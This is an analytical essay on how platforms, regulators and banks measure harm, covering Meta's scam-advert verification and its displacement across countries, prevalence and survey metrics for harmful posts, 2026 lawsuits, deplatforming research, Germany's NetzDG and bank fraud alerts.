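Taiwan was stricter than Japan. A 2023 law required platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. In 2024 regulators, dissatisfied with Meta's progress, extended the requirement to all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam advert it ran. They calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply.

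The change let Meta measure the effect of verification. Before the new rules, about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. Unverified advertisers produced twice as much of this rule-breaking advertising as verified ones. In tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in markets that required it.

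Many of the blocked adverts continued to run in other countries. A document from March 2025 stated that revenue from adverts blocked in Taiwan "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added: "This would go for harm as well." Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would mostly be moving scams from one country to another. Briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, warned that regulators in the countries that received the adverts would probably crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes.

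Shoplifters who find a camera in one shop have to decide whether to try another, and criminologists have found that offenders quite often don't. A scammer who has chosen several countries doesn't have to decide, because the algorithm moves the advert to the others for him. Displacement by an algorithm may therefore be much more common than displacement by people. Taiwan is the clearest measured example of displacement by an algorithm, because the company that ran the algorithm could track the same adverts across borders.

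Reuters did not report how much of the harm moved. Meta recovered much of its lost revenue, but revenue is only a rough guide to harm. Some of the reduction was surely genuine, because the system could not send a scammer's adverts elsewhere if he had chosen Taiwan alone. But the same budget can buy more showings in a cheaper market. Horwitz chose India and Brazil for his test partly because Meta's tools suggested that engagement would cost less there. An advert that moves to such a market may reach more people, although they may have less money to lose.

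Taiwan's government reports much larger falls than Meta's tests did:

| | Meta's tests | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| What fell | Scam adverts | Investment scam adverts; adverts that impersonate someone |
| Size of the fall | As much as 29% | 96%; 94% |
| What caused it | Advertiser verification | Stricter rules, alongside the government's own AI scans of adverts, a portal for public reports and partnerships with companies |
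| Period | Immediately after verification | About a year |

Both sets of figures can be correct, because a near-total fall in two types of scam is compatible with a modest fall overall. Suppose Taiwan had 1,000 scam adverts, of which 300 were of the two types that the ministry reported on. If those 300 fell by 95% and the other 700 did not change, 715 would remain, a fall of 28.5%. The ministry's figures also cover a longer period and reflect several measures, including the threat of large fines. Some scammers may have switched to other types of fraud, such as the bogus health supplements that Chinese advertisers had been selling to Taiwanese shoppers.

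Neither percentage covers people outside the markets with verification. This is reasonable for Taiwan's regulators, whose job is to protect people in Taiwan, and by their own figures they did it well. But adding up such national reductions would overstate the worldwide reduction, because some adverts were rerouted to other countries. A country that received them would also be a poor comparison group for Taiwan, since verification in Taiwan would have increased the number of scam adverts there.

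### What it would cost to check everyone

Meta's staff knew that verifying advertisers everywhere would stop most of the rerouting. According to the documents, this would cost about $2 billion, and Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its total revenue because some advertisers would not or could not pass the check. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 4.8% is roughly $7.9 billion a year. Some of the lost revenue would come from scammers, whom verification is meant to remove, and some from honest businesses that chose not to complete the paperwork.

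The company could have introduced verification in any country in under six weeks, according to the documents, but it chose a "reactive only" approach and waited for laws to require it. In 2024 staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025. They postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, because the leadership had changed its mind.

Meta had a financial incentive to leave scam adverts up. It expected fines of up to $1 billion over them, while the adverts it considered legally riskiest brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In early 2025 it told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take any action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, though Meta spokesman Andy Stone said this was not a hard limit. Verifying every advertiser could have cost 4.8% of revenue.

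Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". There is good evidence that verification alone does not solve the problem. In Meta's own tests, it left at least 71% of scam adverts in place. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that scammers use AI to forge identity documents and can easily buy other people's accounts. When Meta let newly verified Chinese agencies onto its platforms in 2024, half of the advertising they brought in broke its safety rules.

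Still, verifying advertisers addresses a cause of scam adverts that removing the adverts does not. Anyone can buy most adverts with an account that requires only a name and a date of birth, which Meta may never check. A banned scammer can therefore sign up again under another name. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, and an internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. The review did not give the reasons, so identity checks may be only part of the explanation.

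The same thing happened on a larger scale with adverts from China, whose companies may advertise abroad on platforms that Chinese citizens cannot use. In the second half of 2024, a special Meta team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned adverts from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team while the intermediaries who sold the banned adverts were still in business. By mid-2025, the share was back at about 16%. Stone said that Meta had always meant the team to be temporary.

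Meta's global target was to reduce revenue from scams and other banned adverts from 10.1% of total revenue in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. If honest advertising grows quickly enough, this share falls even when people see as many scams as before. That is a weakness in the target, whether or not choosing it knowingly counts as a specification failure.

### What a fall in user reports can show

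Meta's main public evidence that scams have declined is a fall in user reports. In November 2025 Stone said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. In December he said that scam reports had fallen by 50% over the past year, and credited targets Meta had set for the countries with the most scam activity.

Like the thefts in a shop's log, though, reports can fall because people report a smaller share of the scams they see, either because they stop bothering or because they no longer recognise them. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users sent in about 100,000 valid reports a week of scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. People who get no answer may stop reporting, and for this reason Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much a fall in reports shows. The 96% concerned messages, however, while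 the 58% concerned adverts, and people may report the two differently. AI also helps scammers make more convincing adverts, which fewer people will recognise as scams. People who report an advert have usually recognised the scam, so reports may be least informative about the scams that do the most damage.

The tests of penalty bids are better evidence than the worldwide fall in reports over 18 months, which is much harder to interpret. If Meta compared similar groups of users over a short period, their reporting habits had little time to change, so a fall in reports probably meant that they saw fewer scams.

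Figures from outside the company are also inconclusive, but they suggest that the problem is still large. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission that they lost $2.1 billion to scams that began on social media in 2025, eight times as much as in 2020, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC*. Facebook accounted for the largest share, followed by WhatsApp and Instagram. These losses include scams that began with messages or fake listings as well as adverts, and they also depend on victims reporting them. Banks' records of customers' scam losses could provide another check.

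Removal counts are also hard to interpret. Meta (2026) announced in March that it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. An advert removed before anyone reported it may still have reached thousands of people, some of whom may have paid the scammers. A rising number of removals could mean that Meta's detection has improved or that scammers are submitting more adverts.

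The most useful figure would be the number of times users see a scam advert, which Meta could estimate by having reviewers check a random sample of advert views. It already publishes similar estimates for some kinds of harmful post, and the figure of 15 billion a day suggests it can produce one for scams. But Platformer noted in November 2025 that no platform publicly reports how common scams are.

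### Lawsuits and new promises in 2026

In the same March announcement, Meta promised that verified advertisers would account for 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. It said the checks would cover the highest-risk categories, and that the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. If Meta keeps this promise in every country, a scammer blocked in Taiwan will have far fewer other places to advertise, so verification could achieve much more than removing adverts, however many are removed.

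A lot depends on how Meta applies it. Ten per cent of the company's 2024 revenue is about $16 billion, more than twice the $7 billion a year its "higher risk" scam adverts brought in. If Meta misjudges which businesses are low-risk, all of those scams could in principle fit into the part it does not verify. The definition of "verified" also matters. In a 2024 strategy document, Meta noted that by acting voluntarily it could "set our own definitions of verification".

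Verification also still depends partly on where an advert runs. *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) announced checks for advertisers who reach people in Thailand and meet Meta's risk criteria. An advertiser who fails such a check may still be able to reach people in a neighbouring country, which is how the adverts moved out of Taiwan.

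On 7 August 2026, Japanese authorities asked Meta, Google, X, TikTok and LY Corp., which runs LINE, to strengthen their identity checks on advertisers, citing growing losses from adverts that use AI to impersonate celebrities (MLex, *Japan asks Google, Meta, TikTok, others to tighten anti-fraud measures*, 2026). These losses come from several platforms, and AI has made impersonation easier, so they do not prove that Meta's earlier clean-up failed. But two years after the Ad Library searches found nothing, the government evidently still considered the problem unsolved.

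The companies must report by March 2027 how many advertisers they checked and how many adverts they rejected over identity problems, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the request, *SNS等におけるなりすまし詐欺広告に関する対策の強化について概要*. These figures measure the companies' work, and a platform could score well on them while its users lose as much as before. Sensibly, the government will also look at trends in consumer harm when it considers whether to legislate, according to the cabinet's digital plan, *デジタル社会の実現に向けた重点計画* (Cabinet Secretariat, 2026).

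In the United States, the pressure has come mainly through the courts. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that it "knowingly facilitates and profits from billions of scam advertisements" (Fortune, 2026). On 22 October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office) alleges that Meta's targeting tools helped scammers find the people most likely to respond and approach them repeatedly. Meta called the suit "unfounded". *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Stone defended the company by citing the 159 million removed adverts and its expanded verification of advertisers.

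Meta's main legal defence is Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post on them. In March a federal judge in California let investors proceed with a case against Meta over adverts for a fraudulent share scheme, because they had alleged that the scammers used Meta's generative AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America is fighting Meta over the same law in another case, as MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reported in July.

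These cases could change the financial calculations Meta's staff made in 2024. Rhode Island wants the company to repay consumers and give up its profits from scam adverts, as well as pay penalties. If courts regularly ordered this, Meta would lose money in proportion to the damage from each scam it failed to stop, however few people had reported the advert. The state also wants a court order requiring Meta to deal with scam adverts. If Meta obeyed such an order only for users in Rhode Island, its system could spend the scammers' advertising budgets in the other forty-nine states instead.

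## Harmful posts on social media

Meta publishes estimates of how often its users see some kinds of harmful post, including bullying but not scam adverts. These estimates are the best figures that platforms usually report about harmful posts, but they give a poor idea of how many people see one.

### How software finds and removes a post

Platforms look for harmful posts with classifiers, programs that learn from examples people have labelled. A classifier scores each new post by how closely it resembles the harmful examples. Google's Perspective, for instance, gives each comment a toxicity score, which roughly estimates the share of people who would find the comment offensive or disrespectful.

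The platform decides what to do at each score. Suppose it deletes anything above 0.95 immediately, sends anything from 0.7 to 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leaves the rest up unless a user reports it. If managers lower the deletion threshold to 0.9, removals will probably rise the same day, even though what people post hasn't changed. Some of the extra removals will be harmful posts that were waiting for a reviewer. Others will be jokes, news reports, or posts in which victims quote the abuse they received.

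A high count can make things worse for the people who act on it. Meta sends reports of suspected child abuse images to a national clearing house in the United States, which shares them with the police. The commander of New Mexico's internet crimes unit testified that most of the reports he received from Meta were "junk tips". Officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed the material first. This testimony appears in the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, which ordered Meta to have a person check every report of new images involving users in the state. If the number of reports then falls, the police may well catch more offenders.

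### Removals, early detection and prevalence

Platforms mostly report these figures:

| Figure | How the platform calculates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | Counts the posts it took down | Harmful posts that stayed up |
| Share found before a user report | Divides the posts it found itself by all the posts it acted on | Posts that nobody found, and reports it wrongly rejected |
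| Prevalence | Has reviewers check a sample of views, and works out the share that landed on rule-breaking content | Harm that breaks no rule, and how many people the views belong to |

The second figure covers only the posts the platform removes, so it can rise even when the platform catches less harm. Suppose users publish 1,000 rule-breaking posts in a week. The classifier removes 450 before anyone reports them, the platform removes another 50 after users report them, and 500 stay up. The platform can truthfully say that it found 90% of the removed posts before anyone reported them. If it ignores half of those valid reports, it removes only 25 posts in response to users. The figure rises to about 95%, while the number of rule-breaking posts that stay up rises from 500 to 525.

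Prevalence, the share of views that land on rule-breaking posts, is a much better measure. If reviewers check 100,000 randomly chosen views and find that 50 landed on such posts, prevalence is 0.05%. The measure includes posts that the classifier missed and users never reported. It also gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody saw. A platform can still lower prevalence by dropping a rule, because posts that broke only that rule no longer count.

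Even at a prevalence of 0.05%, or one view in 2,000, many users see a rule-breaking post in a given week. Someone who scrolls past 100 posts a day sees 700 a week. If every view carries the same risk, the chance that all 700 are harmless is 0.9995 to the power of 700, or about 70%, so about 30% of these users see at least one rule-breaking post that week. Among users who see 300 posts a day, the share is about 65%.

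The risk isn't the same for everyone, because the platform chooses posts to suit each user. Suppose all the harmful views went to 1% of users. Prevalence would still be 0.05%, but one in twenty of the posts those users saw would break the rules, or 35 a week for someone who sees 700. A teenager whose feed fills with posts about self-harm might be one of those users. A platform could publish the share of users who saw at least one harmful post and the share who saw many, so that readers could tell whether harmful views were spread evenly or concentrated among a few users.

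### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Instagram's researchers surveyed users about bad experiences on the app. They called the survey BEEF, for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. The company already had a survey about experiences that broke its rules, and the researchers wanted to include other things that upset people. They wrote 22 questions, on topics from bullying and unwanted nudity to political posts and app crashes.

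The survey went to a random sample of users around the world. Each person answered five of the 22 questions, chosen at random, by saying whether an experience had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or never. Anyone who reported a recent experience might then be asked where on Instagram it happened, how often, and who was responsible.

Arturo Béjar's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* reports that hundreds of thousands of people took part. Béjar ran Facebook's safety engineering from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his 14-year-old daughter began to receive sexual propositions there. She told him she had reported them and had "not once" got help.

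These are some of the results for users aged 13 to 15:

| Experience in the last seven days | Share of users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Saw nudity or sexual images they did not want to see | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent, bloody or disturbing images that bothered them | 13% |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% |

Boys and girls of this age reported somewhat different problems. About 14% of the boys said someone had bullied them, compared with 9% of the girls. But 27% of the girls had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, compared with 15% of the boys. Ordinary posts such as holiday photographs can have that effect, and no classifier could sensibly remove them.

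The survey also included a small impact evaluation. Instagram had kept an apparently random holdout group of users on a version without the changes its well-being teams had made in the first half of 2021. Researchers asked both groups some of the survey questions, with samples large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence and had less trouble posting, but they worried more about their data. The researchers reported no other significant differences. Instagram could therefore measure whether its safety work changed users' experiences, and the results suggested that six months of that work had a small effect.

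### Béjar's objection and Meta's reply

Béjar argues that Meta answers questions about harm by citing prevalence, a measure that misses most of what distresses people. In 2021 the company put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.08% of views. In the survey, 28% of users said they had witnessed it in the past week.

Both figures can be true. By the same arithmetic as before, at a prevalence of 0.08%, 28% of users would see bullying in a week if each user saw about 60 posts a day. The figures also measure different things, since the survey asked about insults and about leaving people out, much of which breaks no rule. Still, few parents who read "0.08%" would guess that more than one user in four had seen bullying that week, and Béjar is right that the smaller number misleads them.

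Béjar's objection is stronger for sexual advances. About 69% of users who reported a recent advance said it came in a private message, and 94% said the sender was a stranger. A check on views of public posts would miss most of these advances. Even a reviewer who read the messages might find no violation. If a 40-year-old man tells a 13-year-old girl that she looks pretty and asks where she lives, each sentence may be permissible, though she has good reason to be frightened. He wants regulators to make platforms survey teenagers regularly, set targets based on the answers, and publish the results.

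Meta replies that it uses both prevalence and surveys, and that people's own reports are unreliable. Rozen reported in *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition. Mosseri also said that most explicit images travel in private messages, which many users don't want Meta to read.

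Surveys can be inaccurate. A teenager may say that something from a month ago happened in the past week, or answer as a joke. Only about two-thirds of the people who started the BEEF survey finished it, and those with something to complain about may have been more willing to continue. But even if half of the 13% were mistaken, about one young teenager in fifteen would still have received an unwanted advance in a single week. Mosseri's point about privacy is also a good argument for surveys, because they can measure harm in private messages without anyone reading the messages.

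Béjar's proposal carries a risk that he doesn't discuss. Once a company has to meet a target for survey answers, it has a reason to soften the questions, or to ask them in a quiet week. Campbell's law applies to surveys too, so it would be safer for someone other than the platform to run them.

### A survey that covers every platform

Researchers outside Meta have since run such a survey. In *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 between February and December 2025. They asked about experiences in the past four weeks on 20 online services, and about the same experiences offline.

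In their survey, 13.5% of teenagers had seen unwanted sexual images online, compared with 2% offline. For violent imagery, the shares were 10.5% and 1.6%. These numbers are lower than Instagram's, even though the survey covered a period four times as long and many more services. Things may have improved after 2021, since Meta has added protections for teenagers, but the gap could also come from differences between the surveys. BEEF sampled people all over the world, its 19% was for younger teenagers only, and a survey that reaches people through Instagram itself tends to catch its heaviest users. With 482 respondents, the 13.5% could also easily be three points too high or too low.

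Jonathan Haidt, who co-wrote the survey, campaigns to keep children under 16 off social media and published Béjar's essay. If his views had influenced the survey, one would expect its numbers to be higher than Instagram's.

The new survey is especially useful for detecting displacement because it covers more than one app. In it, 42.8% of teenagers who used TikTok said it disrupted their sleep, and 28.3% of teenagers who used Instagram said the same of Instagram. If Instagram's figure falls after a new restriction and TikTok's rises, the teenagers have probably just changed apps, which Instagram could not detect from its own data.

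### What the trials of 2026 decided

Courts have begun to consider whether the statistics Meta published gave people enough information. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that the company had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times, and set the penalty at $375 million. Meta disagreed and said it would appeal, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026).

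In August the judge in the same case, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people. He found that Meta's prevalence reports didn't adequately inform the public about the risks to young users, partly because they were hard to find. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that the reports assess how well Meta detects problems, not how common the problems are. His criticism applies to the figures for removals and for the share of posts found before users report them. It doesn't fully apply to prevalence, because reviewers check a random sample of views and so also count posts the software missed. A better criticism of prevalence is that the reviewers look only for posts that break Meta's rules.

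Much of the evidence concerned causes that removing posts would not address. In an internal test in 2019, Meta found that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers", adults who behaved inappropriately towards children, belonged to teenagers. In 2020, an employee wrote that the feature that suggests people you may know was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking contacts between adults and minors. Biedscheid concluded that these recommendations did the most damage, and barred Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection to it. If Meta complies, fewer of these adults will find children to contact, so there will be fewer messages to detect.

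Another of his orders, which is easier to satisfy without helping anyone, requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5% within five years. The order doesn't define the rate, and nobody can directly observe what share of these images Meta detects because nobody knows how many exist. If Meta measures the rate on a fixed set of test images, its software could improve on that set while offenders learn to make images it doesn't recognise.

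Meta has faced other cases this year:

- A jury in Los Angeles found it to blame in a lawsuit over young people's addiction to social media, and it appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).
- In August it agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle with a large group of states, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reported. Béjar had testified that Meta's internal studies showed much higher rates of harm than it admitted in public.
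- In October it settled with a teenager in the middle of her trial over depression and eating disorders, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

Meta denied the states' allegations, and the settlements are not findings that it did anything wrong. The verdicts don't establish the rate of harm on Instagram either, because a jury can decide that a company misled people without deciding whether the true rate was 13% or 6%.

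### Will teenagers just use another app?

Under the settlement with the states, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Their time on Instagram will almost certainly fall, but whether they sleep more depends on what they do instead. Most teenagers already use another platform. According to the New Mexico judgment, a 2024 survey found that 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram.

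Meta itself made this point in an open letter to TikTok and YouTube, writing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another", as quoted in Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal, pushing new industry standards* (2026). Meta has an interest in saying so, because its rivals would gain the hours it loses. But New Mexico's First Judicial District Court reached a similar conclusion when it refused to impose strict age checks on Meta alone. Biedscheid thought it predictable that such checks would "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms".

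To account for this risk, the settlement requires Meta to pay more and lowers the daily limit for minors to one hour if its main rivals accept similar terms. That gives the states a reason to pursue the other companies, and the terms would hurt Meta less if they succeed.

### Where banned users go

Researchers have studied displacement more closely among adults whose online communities were shut down. The best-known early work concerns Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums. In 2015 Reddit banned several of them for harassment and hate, including one for mocking fat people and one for racism against Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) followed the members afterwards and compared them with similar users of other forums. An unusually large number stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech than before, and the forums they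 moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

This was a clear success for Reddit. But the researchers measured speech only on that site, so they could not tell what the people who left were writing elsewhere.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One consisted of supporters of Donald Trump, the other of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of a sexual partner. Both new sites had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old forums. However, signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters who moved.

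Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts a week, of which 10% are abusive. The forum is banned, and the one that replaces it has 4,000 posts a week, of which 15% are abusive. The number of abusive posts has fallen from 1,000 to 600, and far fewer passers-by will see them. But the damage may not depend on the number of posts. If the few members most likely to attack someone now talk only to each other, the new forum could be more dangerous than the old one, even though it is smaller.

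Later work on the shutdown of a fringe site is less encouraging. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline for several weeks after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Horta Ribeiro and other colleagues (2023) found in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* that Parler's users turned to similar sites, such as Gab, and were as active on fringe sites overall as before. The contrast with Reddit makes sense, since many people on a banned Reddit forum were there because they already used Reddit, and following the forum to a new website took effort. Parler's users had already sought out one alternative to the mainstream and could easily find another.

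Twitter deleted Trump's own account in the same month. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) summarises earlier work which found that his followers' posts became less toxic relative to other users' posts, but that they also used Twitter less. Some of the improvement on Twitter may again have come from people taking their anger to another platform.

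### Germany's NetzDG and attacks on refugees

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz measured what happened to people offline, which none of these other studies did. Their results are the best evidence that moderation can reduce the underlying harm.

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on them surged. In 2017 the German parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, which allowed fines of up to €50 million for large social networks that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. The fines took effect on 1 January 2018.

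The researchers first checked whether the law changed what people posted. They collected every tweet containing the word "refugee" and scored each with Perspective. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in toxicity among users who had been especially toxic before the law with the change among everyone else. Toxicity fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users, relative to the others. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), it fell by about 5%.

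The 5% figure is probably safer. People selected because they were at their worst in one period tend to be a little milder in the next, regardless of the law, and this could account for some of the 19%. The researchers could also see only tweets that Twitter had not deleted, so part of the fall must come from the deletions and part from people writing less hatefully.

To measure the law's offline effect, the researchers used attacks on refugees recorded by a charity, the Amadeu Antonio Stiftung, which logged about 10,000 from 2016 to 2020. The platforms were not involved in this count. If online hate contributed to the attacks, the law should have reduced them most in places where many people had been reading it. The researchers used the number of AfD Facebook followers per capita as a measure of this exposure. They compared each municipality with its own past, after removing changes common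 to the whole country.

Attacks fell more where the AfD had more followers. The law reduced attacks by 1% for each standard deviation in followers, a common measure of how widely places differ. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in places with many and few followers, which makes it less likely that places with many followers were already calming down. The result also held when the researchers accounted for the AfD's vote share, internet use and the number of refugees already living in each place.

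One per cent is small, but it measures only the difference between places, so it would miss any attacks the law prevented equally everywhere. To estimate the effect on the whole country, the researchers combined data from 21 other countries into a "synthetic" Germany, weighted so that its hate crimes before the law matched the real ones. After the law, the real Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic one. This second estimate is rougher, because countries record hate crimes differently and much else happened in Germany in those years that could have affected the number.

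Displacement would probably show up in these figures. If people banned from Facebook had used another app to organise the same attacks, the charity would still have recorded them. If attackers had travelled from towns with many AfD followers to towns with few, the first method would have exaggerated the law's effect, but the national total would not have fallen.

Compared with similar sites and other countries, the networks covered by NetzDG gained 8.1% more unique users, possibly because people who had found them too unpleasant came back. These gains came from moderation as a whole, not from classifiers alone, since much of the work under the law began with a user's complaint and ended with a human reviewer's decision. The researchers also warn that a full assessment would have to consider whether the law undermined freedom of speech, which is harder to measure than attacks.

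The law's effect was twice as large on attacks by several people as on attacks by one person, which suggests that it made attacks harder to coordinate. A long-running German household survey showed no sign that social media users had come to feel more warmly towards refugees, even among AfD supporters. The hostility that led to the attacks seems to have remained, but fewer people managed to act on it together.

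## Bank alerts for fraud and money laundering

Banks check payments by having a model score each one. Banks that adopt a better model often announce that it has reduced their alerts. Fewer alerts usually help their staff and honest customers, but criminals may be stealing and laundering as much money as before.

### How a score becomes an alert

Suppose a woman tries to send £2,000 at two in the morning, from a new phone, to an account she has never paid. The bank's model, trained on past payments, scores how suspicious this one looks. Some models also use data on how customers use the app, because people may type differently when a caller is telling them what to enter. If the score exceeds the bank's threshold, the system sends an alert. The bank might then show her a warning, hold the payment or phone her.

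Now suppose customers make 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the bank replaces its old model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Fraudulent payments caught | 700 | 720 |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 300 | 280 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 19,300 | 7,280 |

Alerts fall by 60%, but missed fraud falls by only about 7%, from 300 payments to 280, and criminals try as often as before. The new model is still a clear improvement because it flags 12,020 fewer genuine payments, and staff find one fraud in every 11 alerts instead of one in 29.

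The bank could also have cut its alerts to 8,000 by keeping the old model and raising the threshold. It might then have caught only 500 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments. Anyone who saw only the number of alerts would think the two changes equally good.

Fraud is usually rarer than in this example. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 0.015% of card payments in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway were fraudulent in 2024, or 150 in a million. A model that wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine payments would produce about 5,000 false alerts per million payments and catch at most 150 frauds. Each false alert takes up staff time and may hold up an honest customer's payment. Staff who dismiss many false alerts in a row may also dismiss a real one.

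### HSBC and money laundering

Fraud victims usually notice eventually that their money is gone, so a bank learns about many of the frauds its model missed. Money launderers don't report themselves, so the bank has no list of missed laundering cases to check its model against.

Banks have traditionally looked for laundering with fixed rules, such as an alert for any cash deposit above a certain amount. When Google Cloud (2023) launched a product to replace such rules, it said that more than 95% of alerts were found to be false on first review. It said about 98% of alerts never led to a suspicious activity report, which is how a bank tells the authorities about a customer. Launderers can also learn the rules and keep their deposits just under the limit. Google's product instead gives each customer a risk score.

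HSBC developed the system with Google and first tried it in 2021. The bank now uses it as its "core detection platform" across its transactional banking, according to AML Intelligence (2025). HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the bank checks about 980 million transactions a month and finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false positives.

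Suppose a bank had 1,000 alerts, of which 20 led to a report, in line with Google's figure. With HSBC's gains, it would have about 390 false alerts and 40 to 80 real cases, so its investigators would find at least twice as many real cases while checking fewer than half as many alerts. But the number of cases found can also rise because there is more crime to find, as with the scam adverts that Meta removed. HSBC does not estimate how much money criminals still launder through its accounts.

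Investigators could get better evidence by examining in depth a random sample of customers the model did not flag, much as Meta's reviewers check a sample of views. This would let them estimate how many launderers the model misses. Testers working with the bank could also try to move money the way launderers do and record how much gets through. The police sometimes learn what launderers charge, and those fees should have gone up if laundering has become harder.

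Launderers who leave HSBC may go to another bank. Suppose HSBC closes a shell company's account, and the company opens one at a smaller bank that still relies on the old rules. HSBC gets no more alerts about the company and the smaller bank never flags it, but the company's owners launder as much as before. A bank can also reduce its alerts by closing the accounts of customers who often set them off, including honest shopkeepers who handle a lot of cash.

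HSBC's figures cover only its own customers, so they can't show how often this happens. The authorities are better placed to find out because they receive reports from many banks. They could check how many of the customers one bank drops appear in another bank's reports, although this would miss customers who moved to a bank too careless to report them.

Much stolen money passes through "mules", people who let criminals use their bank accounts. British firms disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the banks' trade body, UK Finance, compiles from its members' data. But a criminal who loses one mule can recruit another with an account elsewhere.

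### Europe: stolen passwords and deceived customers

Payment fraud leaves better records than laundering. In unauthorised fraud, the criminal makes the payment himself, for example with a stolen card number. In authorised fraud, he persuades the customer to make it, perhaps by posing as her bank or selling her a fake investment.

Since 2020, EU law has required "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. Customers have to prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. This stops a thief who has only the password, but it doesn't stop a payment that a customer was tricked into making, because she is the account holder.

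The check does seem to work against thieves. In 2024, card payments within the EEA were twice as likely to be fraudulent if they had not gone through it, even though banks may skip the check for payments they consider low-risk. Payments to recipients outside the EEA, where the law does not require the check, had 17 times the fraud rate of domestic payments, though foreign sellers may be riskier for other reasons too.

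Meanwhile, deception made up a growing share of fraud by credit transfer, meaning an ordinary bank transfer:

| Period | Deception's share of transfer fraud by value | By number of payments |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 57% | 43% |
| Second half of 2022 | 62% | 47% |
| First half of 2023 | 63% | 48% |
| Second half of 2023 | 67% | 61% |
| First half of 2024 | 71% | 69% |
| Second half of 2024 | 76% | 72% |

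These shares would rise if criminals switched from stealing passwords to deceiving people, or if deception grew on its own. The amounts suggest that most of the recent change was growth. Transfer fraud rose by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, and deception's share of it rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Deception therefore grew by roughly €540 million, while other transfer fraud fell by only about €55 million. Even if that entire fall came from criminals switching to deception, it would explain only about a tenth of the growth. The number of payments changed in a similar way. Card fraud also rose, by 4% to €1.3 billion, so a shift away from it can't explain the growth either.

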